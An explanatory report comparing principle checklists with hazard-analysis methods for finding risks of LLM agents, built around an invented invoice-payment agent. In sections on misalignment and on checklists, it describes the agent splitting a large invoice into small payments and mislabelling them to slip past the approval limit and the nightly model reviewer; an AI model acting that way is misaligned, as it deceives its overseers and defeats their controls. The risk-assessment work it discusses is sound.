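# Do principle checklists or hazard analysis find more of the risks of AI agents?

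## What are the two ways of looking for an agent's risks, and what would count as finding more?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. It might search a database, send an email or move money. Organisations that deploy agents have two main ways of working out beforehand what could go wrong. Some start with general values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and ask how an agent might violate each. Others start with a description of the particular agent and its surroundings, and use methods from safety engineering and computer security to study how that system could cause harm. There are few direct comparisons of which way finds more risks. The answer also depends on what "more" means, and people who compare methods have meant several different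 things by it.

### The payment agent

The same invented example illustrates all the methods. A company uses a payment agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, updates supplier records, including bank details, and pays invoices of up to €1,000 without approval. For larger invoices, it asks a clerk to approve the payment. It keeps notes between sessions, such as that a certain supplier bills twice a month. Each night a second model reviews the agent's logs and flags anything that looks odd.

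This arrangement is ordinary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes agents built from the same parts: a model, instructions, memory, tools, controls and logging. It also gives human approval of payments above a set amount as an example of a common level of oversight. The agent has several of the features that IMDA treats as raising risk: it moves money, takes in text from outsiders, stores information across sessions and does things that are hard to undo.

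### Losses, hazards, failure modes and risks

Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system find unacceptable, such as a thief getting the company's money. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, illustrate the difference with a nuclear plant. A release of radioactive material is the hazard, and whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. For the payment agent, a hazard would be a supplier record that contains someone else's bank account details. No money is lost until an invoice arrives, and even then the bank might recall the payment. But the company controls its records and does not control thieves or banks, so it makes sense to guard the records.

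A failure mode is one way a part or step can fail to do its job, such as the model reading a 1 as a 7 in an account number. A failure mode can cause the hazard, but so can a forged email that the agent processes exactly as its instructions require. Khlaaf (2023) makes this point in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticising AI researchers who equate safety with a system doing what its designers intended. In safety engineering, harm caused by the intended behaviour also counts.

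*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk from international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The safety definition fits this report's question better. In published comparisons of methods, however, "a risk" often just means an entry on a list, which may be a loss, a hazard, a failure mode or a cause. Much of the difficulty in counting risks comes from this mixing of categories.

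### Where the list comes from

A principle checklist is a list of questions or risks derived from general values. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) used something close to one in *The Perils of Agency*, when they interviewed 35 IBM developers about their agents. They showed each developer eight principles, including privacy, fairness and accountability, and asked which three concerned them most. The developer then rated agent risks that the researchers had sorted under those principles. An advantage of such a list is that someone who has never seen the agent can write it. A question about fairness might lead the company to notice that its agent pays large suppliers sooner than small ones, which a search for broken parts could easily miss.

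The drawback is that the list is not specific to the system. Khlaaf objects that collections of harms do not show how a harm applies to a specific system, how likely it is there, or how to find it. IMDA grants that transparency, accountability and fairness "need to be translated in practice for agents". For the payment agent, accountability has to become a more specific question, such as who answers for a €900 payment that no person saw.

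A hazard analysis, by contrast, starts from one particular system and systematically studies how it could cause harm. Three methods recur in the literature. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), analysts list how each part can fail and score the consequences. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each intended function. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), they examine how each command in a control system could be unsafe. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. Both methods begin by mapping the system, so the team first interviewed eight developers and evaluators and ran workshops with 15 artists. The map limits what the analyst can find, and Rismani and colleagues warn that results can differ drastically with the scope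 the analyst chooses.

A threat catalogue falls between the two. It lists known attacks or failures collected from incidents, research and expert experience. Because it draws on what has happened to other systems, it is usually more concrete than a principle, but it is also written without examining the agent being assessed. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) makes a similar distinction between classifications of risk derived from concepts and those derived from data.

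Real projects mix these sources. STPA itself starts with values. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask stakeholders what they care about and to restate each answer as a loss. Rismani and colleagues showed their artists a ready-made classification of harms before running the engineering methods. A hazard analysis differs from a checklist because the analyst then traces each loss through a description of the actual system.

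People often call the two approaches "top-down" and "bottom-up", but these labels are misleading. Lee and colleagues use "top-down" for governance frameworks, expert analyses and taxonomies, which suggests that hazard analysis is bottom-up. Safety engineers use the same words for the direction of reasoning within an analysis. Lecture notes from the University of Bremen's *Systeme hoher Sicherheit und Qualität* (2017) classify FMEA and HAZOP as bottom-up, since both start from faults or deviations and are used to work out whether these could lead to a hazard. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also classifies FMEA as bottom-up, because FMEA works upwards from the smallest components, but it classifies STPA, another hazard analysis method, as top-down.

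Asking whether someone who had never seen the system could have written the list sorts the methods better than asking whether they are top-down. "Top-down" covers both a list of principles and STPA, but the second step of STPA is to model who or what commands each part of the real system and what feedback comes back. Like FMEA, STPA needs design documents and people who know the system, yet sorting by direction would separate the two and group STPA with the checklist.

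### Five meanings of "more"

The number of entries is the easiest thing to measure. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis (which reasons back from an accident to its causes) to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The researchers defined a method's effectiveness as the number of different safety requirements it yielded. STPA yielded the most, though it took inexperienced analysts longer. This count is informative, but it cannot show how many requirements there were to find.

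To check what share of the risks each method caught, a researcher needs a reference set of accidents that later happened or faults that someone planted. A company would probably care about this measure most, but it is also the hardest to get. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases of AI incidents, an obvious source, rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that drew public attention over those that were most probable or severe.

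A third measure is novelty, or what a method finds that earlier lists or methods had not. The developers Lee and colleagues interviewed together raised ten agent risks, three of which had no full counterpart in the AI Risk Atlas, the collection behind the study's questionnaire: agents violating their own policies, compounding errors and compounding delays. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios. Leveson devised STPA, so independent tests deserve more weight. In one, Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from STPA and FMEA on a collision-avoidance system for cars.

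Severity matters because one entry about an emptied bank account may be as important as fifty about clumsy wording. Detail about causes matters too. "Accountability may be unclear" and "the clerk approves the amount without seeing that the account number changed yesterday" each count as one entry, but an engineer can learn what to fix only from the second.

A study of a London blood-thinner clinic shows how much these measures can differ. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops there on one day, with matched groups of five staff. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and listed 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a structured brainstorm built on "what if" questions, for two hours and listed 61. The totals were similar, but 42 of the FMEA group's risks had no match on the SWIFT list, and 33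 of the SWIFT group's had none on the FMEA list. The FMEA group singled out 12 hazards with the highest risk rating for further analysis, and none had a full match on the SWIFT list. The groups also judged severity differently. Two of the three risks that the SWIFT group thought most important appeared on the FMEA list, but the FMEA group had not rated them as high.

The same study shows why raw counts mislead. The SWIFT group wrote that a patient might be unaware of an invitation to the clinic. The FMEA group covered the same ground with two entries, one for invitations sent from the hospital and one for invitations sent from the community service. An analyst could easily do this on purpose with the payment agent. One analyst writes "a supplier record may hold the wrong account". Another writes three entries, for a misread digit, a forged email and an outdated note. The second list is three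 times as long, and its extra detail about causes is worth having, but it covers no additional hazard. House style also affects the count. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts with more than about seven to ten system-level hazards to consider merging some.

It is also not obvious when two entries match. Two of the researchers compared the clinic's lists independently, and their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had to add a category for partial matches before they could settle their remaining disagreements by discussion.

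### Estimating what neither method found

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how many items both have missed. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later makes a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch carry marks, the lake must hold many that the biologist has never seen.

For risks, let N be the unknown total, n1 and n2 the numbers that two methods find, and m the number that both find. Suppose that the second method is just as likely to find a risk that the first method found as any other risk. Then its share of the first method's list should equal its share of the whole:

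m / n1 = n2 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m.

If two methods find 20 and 15 risks, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together they found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, so about 21 remain unfound. The first method found 40% of the estimated total and the second 30%. Chapman's version of the formula corrects a bias in small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives 47.

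Potts and colleagues made this calculation for their clinic, counting each partial match as half, and got about 190 risks. The two workshops had raised roughly 110 between them. The same formula would give about 150 if partial matches counted as full matches, and about 260 if they counted as no match.

Entries that describe no real risk also distort the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links inside a computer-checked mathematical proof, gives the exact error when one list is complete and correct. If only 12 of the other list's 15 entries are real, the estimate is 15/12 of the true total, or 25% too high.

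A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent, which they rarely are. If the payment agent really has 80 risks, and both teams find the same 6 because those are obvious, the formula still gives 50. At the clinic, both workshops had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of tasks, which covered only the service itself. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group had much chance of finding a risk outside the diagram, so we can learn little about such risks from the figure of 190.

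Dependence can also make the estimate too high, and it may well do so for checklists and hazard analyses. If one method focuses mainly on values and the other mainly on parts, they will overlap less than chance would predict, so m will be too small. If they don't overlap, the simple formula gives no estimate. Software engineers use capture-recapture to decide when they can stop inspecting a document for defects, and having more inspectors gives them some protection against this problem. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. With two lists, the result is best read as a warning that many risks remain unfound.

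### Three kinds of failure that a total can hide

Two lists of equal length can also contain different kinds of failure. Three kinds matter especially for agents, because a search through the parts one at a time may miss them.

An emergent failure is harm that arises from the interaction of parts, none of which has failed by itself. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the cars were disabled and had to be towed away, although the devices and the ferries all worked. For the payment agent, suppose that a supplier's billing software sends reminders under a new invoice number. The agent pays every new invoice number once, as instructed, so the company pays the same bill twice. The nightly reviewer checks that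 each payment has an invoice, so it finds no problem with either payment.

In a multi-step failure, harm builds up over a sequence of actions, each of which may look acceptable. IMDA's example is an agent that invents a stock figure early on and then reorders far too much or too little. The payment agent can fail more slowly, through the notes it keeps. In March it pays an invoice that lacks an order number, after the clerk confirms it by phone, and notes that this supplier's invoices are fine without one. In April it relies on the note and skips the phone call. By June it is treating similar suppliers the same way, and it pays for goods that nobody ordered.

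A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Koessler and Schuett use the word only when the problem lies in the goals a system pursues, which distinguishes misalignment from a mistake. Suppose the company tells the payment agent to settle every invoice before its due date, but the clerk is slow to approve payments. The agent splits a €3,000 invoice into four payments of €750 and logs them as separate purchases so that the nightly reviewer will not object. The agent has not misread anything, and every tool has worked. This is also a multi-step failure, because each payment looks acceptable on its own. Anyone who compares methods by kind of failure therefore has to decide how to classify such cases before counting them.

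## What does a checklist drawn from principles find in an agent, and what does it miss?

Checking an agent against a principle such as accountability usually takes three steps. First, the principle becomes a requirement, which is something the organisation has to do. Then the requirement becomes an answerable question about one particular agent. Finally, if the answer is worrying, the analyst records it as a risk.

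IMDA's framework for agents covers the first of these steps. The current version dates from May 2026 and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It describes what organisations should do in practice. The table traces three of its principles to a possible risk of the payment agent.

| Principle | Requirement | Question about the payment agent | Risk entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A person approves high-stakes and irreversible actions | Which of these actions can the agent take alone? | The agent can change a supplier's bank details without anyone's approval |
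| Transparency | Logs record what the agent did and decided | Could someone work out later why the agent made a payment? | The logs leave out the stored notes that the agent relied on |
| Fairness | The agent's actions do not lead to unfair outcomes for some groups | Do some suppliers wait longer for their money without good reason? | The agent queries Polish invoices more often than English ones, so Polish suppliers wait longer |

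The accountability question works very well here. IMDA's examples of actions that need approval include editing sensitive data and making payments. The company requires approval only for payments above a set amount, so the clerk sees large payments but never sees a change of bank details, which moves no money when the agent makes it. A record with the wrong bank details is the main hazard in this system, and IMDA's requirement, written without any knowledge of the company, leads straight to it.

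The remedy depends on how the wrong details would get into the record, which the question does not cover. If the agent misreads a digit, a clerk can catch the mistake by comparing the record with the supplier's email. If the email is forged, the record will match it, so the clerk has to phone the supplier.

The transparency question is easier to answer badly. The payment agent has logs, so an analyst in a hurry would mark the item as satisfied. Only someone who knows that the agent keeps notes between sessions would think to ask whether the logs record them. Without the notes, the logs might show that the agent paid an invoice with no order number, but not why.

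The fairness question leads to the risk of paying vendors late, which costs the company nothing. IMDA gives biased selection of vendors as an example of an unfair action, and late payment is similar. An analysis that started from the company's own losses could easily leave this risk out.

People can derive different questions from the same principle. Accountability could equally have led to the question of who owns each part of the system. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, answered that question for agents that draft internal reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes in the model, and the users check each draft. If the payment company asked the same question, it might find that nobody is responsible for retesting the agent after its model changes. An analyst who derived a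 different question from accountability might miss that gap.

The three questions in the table wouldn't reveal the risk that the agent pays the same bill twice because a reminder arrived under a new invoice number. The agent has authority to make both payments, the reasons for them are in the logs, and no supplier suffers. IMDA does warn about errors that spread from step to step, agents with conflicting goals, and behaviour that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone, but these warnings don't follow from transparency, accountability or fairness. IMDA added its discussion of systemic and multi-agent risks in the version that incorporated the companies' feedback, and cites research on how such systems fail. It also recommends threat modelling and tracing how untrusted data moves through a system's workflows. So this official framework already borrows from threat catalogues and points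 readers to methods that examine the particular system.

### What 35 developers raised

Lee and colleagues' interviews at IBM show how developers respond to a list of risks organised by principles. The researchers took 22 agent risks from the AI Risk Atlas, which combines entries from several frameworks, and sorted them by hand under eight principles, rather than deriving the risks from the principles. The principles were privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; fairness; performance and testing; accountability; human-centred values; and human, social and environmental wellbeing.

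The sorting mattered because each developer rated only the risks under the three principles they had chosen. "Misaligned actions", for example, came under human-centred values. Of the first 20 developers in the study's table of participants, only one chose that principle and so was asked about misalignment. Someone worried about an agent that deceives its overseers could reasonably have looked for that risk under reliability and safety, where it wasn't listed.

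In the interviews, the researchers asked each developer to recall the last time their team had discussed a risk related to each chosen principle. Ten agent risks came up:

- inaccurate models (19 of the 35 developers)
- actions that nobody can explain or trace (16)
- leaks of confidential or personal information (14)
- attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data an agent uses (10)
- agents violating their own policies (8)
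- behaviour that nobody can reproduce (8)
- unclear responsibility for an agent's actions (8)
- compounding errors (7)
- compounding delays (4)
- unauthorised use (3)

The atlas did not fully capture three risks: policy violations, compounding errors and compounding delays. Policy violations arise because developers usually write an agent's rules into its prompt, and the agent can break them. One developer said that the constraints "are not really constraints". The atlas partly covers this risk, since its entry on misaligned actions mentions actions that conflict with policies. Errors compound when one component passes a mistake to the next, and delays compound because every extra tool or check takes time.

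Two of these three gaps concern the effects of components working together. This is some evidence that a list of separate risks can miss such effects, but it comes from only one list. IMDA's framework includes both unauthorised actions and compounding errors, so developers using it would have seen two of the three risks.

The other seven risks are weaker evidence about how good the atlas is. The developers had already filled in a questionnaire based on it, and the interviews started from the principles, so they may have mentioned some risks because they had just read about them. The study also had no group that worked without principles. All 35 developers worked for IBM and had experience of addressing agent risks. A less experienced team might have got more from the list, or might have thought of fewer risks beyond it.

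Lee and colleagues also found that developers paid more attention to risks that could stop their product from working or selling than to wider social harms. Among the first 20 participants, 13 chose reliability and safety as one of their three principles, while two chose wellbeing and one chose fairness. The questionnaire listed effects on jobs, human dignity, human agency and the environment under wellbeing, but a developer could avoid considering them by choosing other principles.

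Lee and colleagues suggest that developers had few occasions to raise these harms because the company's ways of identifying risks were organised around the product. They don't conclude that the developers were unaware of the harms. They contrast the developers' concerns with a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the public's top concerns about AI. The contrast is clearer for jobs than for privacy, since 14 developers raised leaks of confidential or personal information.

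If a company wants a checklist to reveal social harms, it should probably not let the product team choose which principles apply. But a team required to answer a question about jobs may still answer it in one line.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Interviews can show which risks people mention, but not how many of the known risks a document covers. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure that coverage for 16 security and governance frameworks. They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a small US organisation, in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency.

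The team first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then used generative AI to propose threats for each component and connection in it. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates. The team then planned a literature search for each threat, and these searches were still under way when they published. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories, which they used to score the frameworks.

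A framework scored 1 on an item if it offered minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific way of reducing the threat. Its coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2. The table shows some of the results.

| Framework | What it is | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five documents on agent security, including a list of ten top risks | 65.3% |
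| CDAO Generative AI toolkit | A US defence department toolkit built on five ethical principles | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | A list of threats to agents, with defences | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems | 52.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A governance framework, scored together with NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning | 48.7% |
| GAO AI Accountability Framework | Practices and audit questions for US federal agencies | 40.9% |
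| DIU responsible AI guidelines | Guidance from the US defence department's innovation unit | 6.2% |

The threat catalogues generally did better than the governance documents. OWASP, a software security non-profit, came first with documents written specifically for agents and illustrated with real incidents. But the principles-based toolkit from CDAO, the US defence department's digital and AI office, tied for second.

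Two documents in the study, CDAO's toolkit and the defence department's Responsible AI Strategy, start from the same five principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The strategy sets goals and assigns offices to pursue them, and it offered moderate guidance on only 27 threats and specific guidance on none. The toolkit requires teams to prevent prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), test the system by attacking it, and monitor it for changes in behaviour, and it lists about 100 tools for such work. Since the principles are the same, the difference must come from the detail written under them. This makes it hard to say how many threats a principle checklist covers in general.

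Even the best scores are much lower when only the higher of the two passing grades, specific guidance, is counted. OWASP covered 126 of the 193 items but gave specific guidance on only 28, or 14.5%. MITRE ATLAS gave specific guidance on 9.8%, and both catalogues were clearly ahead of CDAO's toolkit, at about 5%.

A framework can get a moderate score on a threat while giving an auditor little help in finding it. The framework from GAO, the US government's audit office, got a moderate score on 79 items and a specific score on none. One of its practices requires traceability, and Nguyen and colleagues count this towards coverage of the threat that one agent impersonates another in the logs. An auditor who asked about traceability might discover that threat, but only if they already knew how impersonation works.

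One of the study's own entries describes systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit it on a Friday afternoon, when the reviewers are about to leave. For the payment agent, this more specific description suggests asking whether a €5,000 invoice is approved automatically when the clerk is on holiday. IMDA's requirement that a person should approve important payments is compatible with either answer.

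The 16 frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231. This category covers threats that arise because an agent may act differently when given the same input. Data leakage was next lowest at 1.340, followed by the exploitation of trust between agents at 1.369. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored data, had the highest average, at 1.578.

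Five items got the lowest score under every framework. Two concern specialised planning algorithms, and a third concerns data leaking through one of those algorithms. It is hard to see how any document could offer specific guidance on a fourth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks".

### How far to trust the scores

OWASP covers 65.3% of all the items in the study. Its overall share can't be higher than its share in every category, so it must cover at least 65.3% of the items in some category. This contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category.

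The category averages confirm this. Let p be the share of items on which a framework scores at least 2, and q the share on which it scores 3. Every item contributes 1 point, items that score at least 2 contribute a second, and items that score 3 contribute a third. So:

average = 1 + p + q.

Since q cannot be larger than p, the average is at most 1 + 2p, so p is at least (average − 1) / 2. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so it covers at least 58% of that category. It also covers more than half of memory poisoning, where it averages 2.12, and MITRE ATLAS covers more than half of trust exploitation, where it averages 2.09.

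The claim in the abstract is probably about the average of all 16 frameworks. In a caption, Nguyen and colleagues report that no category reaches 1.6, the score at which they consider a majority of frameworks to provide meaningful coverage. This describes the field as a whole, so OWASP could still cover most of several categories.

The list of threats is a bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to propose the threats, and in describing their method they mention one expert, who reviewed the first pass. They say the entries are plausible attacks, which need not correspond to confirmed weaknesses or to anything attackers have done. Some entries overlap. For example, two of the detailed entries under agents' use of tools both describe tools that run unseen when a user accepts a suggestion on screen. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report whether a second person would have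 given the same scores, which matters because the coverage figure depends on the line between minimal and moderate guidance.

The number of items in each category also affects the ranking. Non-determinism and data leakage have 34 items each, while injection has seven, so a framework gains almost five times as much from fully covering non-determinism as from fully covering injection. These counts depend on how the threats were divided into items, and don't measure how often each kind of attack happens or how much damage it does.

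NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was also at a disadvantage because of how the threats were generated. The team prompted the model to propose threats and explain how each differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, to avoid repeating what NIST's publications, including the framework, had covered. They then scored the framework against the resulting list, so its 48.7% partly measures how well it covers threats chosen because they were absent from it.

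The list also covers only security, so a governance document gets no credit for its questions about unfair treatment, lost jobs or honest mistakes. A list of 193 social harms might well have reversed the ranking.

Finally, the scores measure the guidance in a document, not what a person would find by using it. CDAO's toolkit may help a company block a forged instruction that nobody there had thought of, and a team might use a broad question about accountability to find a risk that the document never mentions. To compare how well the methods find risks, researchers would have to give the documents to teams and compare the risks they list. The study is reasonable evidence that the catalogues contain more specific security advice than most governance documents, but much weaker evidence about which documents would help a team find more risks.

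### Mixing principles with a description of the system

Some researchers have tried to keep the convenience of a ready-made list but fit it better to the agent. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which they developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The framework starts from what an agent is made of and what it can do.

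An organisation examines four components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), three aspects of design (how agents connect, what each may access, and how people monitor them) and 13 capabilities, such as running code, managing files and carrying out business transactions. For each of these, it considers three ways to fail: the agent performs badly or is misaligned, someone manipulates the agent, or a tool or resource malfunctions. It then links the failure to a harmful result, such as a data breach or a biased decision. Khoo and colleagues call these results hazards, though they are closer to what safety engineers call losses.

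Twenty elements and three ways to fail make 60 combinations. For the payment agent, an analyst who combines managing files and data with manipulation by an outsider will quickly think of a forged email that puts a thief's account number in a supplier's record. That entry describes both a cause and a result. Combining memory with agent failure is also promising, because it points to the notes that gradually lead the agent to skip its phone calls.

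The double payment fits less well. The agent follows its instructions, nobody manipulates it and its tools all work. An analyst could perhaps call the supplier's billing software an inadequate resource, but would probably do so only after noticing the problem some other way. Khoo and colleagues describe their categories as an aid to brainstorming, not a rigid classification, so the poor fit isn't a decisive objection. But it does suggest that going through elements one at a time will not reliably reveal problems that arise between them.

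They also suggest keeping only those risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps far-fetched combinations off the list, but it also removes some of the advantage of looking at the particular agent. The rule would exclude a failure that a company has discovered but nobody has published. An organisation could avoid this by keeping such entries on a separate list until it has tested them.

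The 2026 Singapore Consensus report combines the two approaches by starting from hazards, rather than principles, and then assigning principles to them. For the payment agent, an analyst would start with the hazard "a supplier record contains someone else's bank details" and then ask which principles bear on it. Accountability would bear on who approves changes to the record, and transparency on whether anyone could trace them. Every principle is then tied to something that could go wrong, but it is only as useful as the hazards it is tied to. If nobody lists the late payment of Polish suppliers as a hazard, fairness may never come up. The questionnaire by Lee and colleagues has the same limitation, because they also began with risks and sorted them under principles.

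### When is a principle checklist worth using?

The best argument for principle checklists is that they include people and duties that a hazard analysis may leave out. Safety engineers can include any loss that stakeholders care about, but only if they ask the right stakeholders. A company analysing its payment agent is unlikely to consult a supplier who gets paid late, or a future employee who never learns to check an invoice because the agent does it. IMDA warns about this loss of skill and its effect on business continuity. If the agent went offline after three years, the company might have nobody who could do the agent's work.

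Legal duties are another reason to use a checklist. If a supplier is a sole trader, its bank details may be personal data, and the company has to handle them lawfully even if no engineer can describe an accident that would result from mishandling them. Eleven of the 35 IBM developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues said they ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking rules, and laws such as the EU's AI Act pushed teams to act. But 15 described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to lie outside their job. A checklist question that requires a named person to answer for such a risk would address this directly.

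Checklists also take little effort to apply, because the same list can serve hundreds of agents and people without safety training can use it. Khoo and colleagues argue that assessing every agent in depth is unsustainable in the long run, and that threat modelling is highly complex for developers who lack security training. Nine of the IBM developers described having little established guidance to rely on, and for a team in that position an imperfect list is much better than nothing.

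A short list can be enough to decide which tasks to give an agent. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, assessed an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went to the agent alone. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings, stayed with people. Dayos could decide to keep the agent away from security settings without knowing every way it could damage them. The case study doesn't report how many risks the exercise found or missed.

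The same three questions would help with the payment agent. Paying the wrong bank account could be expensive, and the company may not get the money back. Bank details probably change rarely enough for a clerk to check each change. So the company could require approval for every change without first working out every way a wrong account number might arrive.

The best argument against checklists is that they don't describe how harm happens. This matters most once a company has some protection in place, because it can then easily answer "yes" when asked whether a control exists. The payment agent has human approval, logs and a nightly review, so it would do well on many checklists, but all three controls can still fail. The agent can split an invoice to stay below the approval limit, the logs can omit the notes, and the reviewer can accept two payments for the same bill because each has its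 own invoice.

Developers at IBM had noticed this problem with their own controls. Seventeen of the 35 worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because another language model did the checking. One told Lee and colleagues that adding such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". To understand causes and controls, the researchers used bow-tie diagrams rather than the list of principles. Each developer drew one risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marked which controls acted on each cause or consequence.

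A better checklist can reduce the problem by including questions about whether controls work. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If the clerk approves every request within two seconds, the clerk is probably not checking them. But these figures would look normal if the agent split its invoices, since the clerk would never receive the payments that mattered. To notice the splitting, someone has to follow an invoice through the system and ask at each step what the clerk and the reviewer can see.

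## What do FMEA and HAZOP find when an agent is examined part by part?

FMEA and HAZOP are long-established methods for examining a system piece by piece. FMEA scores the ways each part can fail, and HAZOP applies guide words to each intended function. Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and in US nuclear plants, while HAZOP comes from process industries such as chemicals. Few people have published applications of either method to an LLM agent.

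### FMEA on the payment agent

Analysts can run an FMEA on a whole system, a component or a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. List the functions. The payment agent updates supplier records, for example, and asks a clerk to approve large invoices.
2. List the failure modes of each function.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
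4. Identify the cause and score how often it occurs from 1 to 10.
5. Work out how anyone would notice, and score the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Decide what to do, starting with the highest numbers.

In an FMEA, a higher detection score usually means that a failure is more likely to go undetected. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, an FMEA of software that plans radiotherapy, uses the score this way. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give higher priority to failures that are easier to notice.

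Here are three rows of an FMEA for the payment agent, with invented scores for severity, occurrence and detection, in that order:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Scores | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update supplier records | The record holds the wrong bank account | The agent acts on a forged email | The company pays a thief | 9 × 3 × 6 | 162 |
| Update supplier records | The record holds the wrong bank account | The agent misreads a digit | The payment goes astray | 9 × 2 × 3 | 54 |
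| Ask the clerk for approval | The clerk gets a duplicate reminder about an invoice they have already approved | The approval and the reminder cross | The clerk wastes a few minutes | 4 × 7 × 6 | 168 |

The wrong bank account has two rows because a forged email is harder to detect than a misread digit and needs a different remedy. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* also scores the same failure separately for each cause. In its FMEA of a clinical workflow, a faulty prediction by the AI model scores 5 if the cause is a hardware failure, 30 if it is improper input and 240 if the model is not robust.

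An FMEA's findings depend heavily on how the analyst words the functions. If the function is "copy new bank details from the supplier's email into the record", an agent that copies a thief's details from a forged email has performed it correctly, so there is no failure to list. If the function is "keep each supplier's true bank details on record", the forged email is an obvious way for it to fail. Software teams often write functions in the first style because it describes what they built.

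### Why the nuisance outranks the theft

According to the scores in the table, the company should deal with duplicate reminders before forged emails. That order is wrong, and it comes from multiplying the ratings.

Each score is only a rank. An occurrence score of 6 means that something happens more often than it would at 3, but not necessarily twice as often. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual definition of risk, which uses real quantities:

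R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Here fᵢ is how many times a year event i happens and cᵢ is what it costs each time. Suppose a duplicate reminder costs €5 of the clerk's time and happens 200 times a year, while a forged email costs €40,000 and succeeds once every five years. The reminders cost €1,000 a year and the forged emails cost €8,000 a year on average. One forged email costs 8,000 times as much as one duplicate reminder, but its severity score is only 2.25 times as high.

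This compression matters particularly for agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and a ten-point scale squeezes that difference into a small range.

Small gaps between the products also mean very little. If the company raised any one of the forged email's three scores by a point, its product would become 180, 189 or 216 and move ahead of the reminder's. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, so quite different failures often tie. For example, 10 × 1 × 6 and 2 × 5 × 6 both equal 60.

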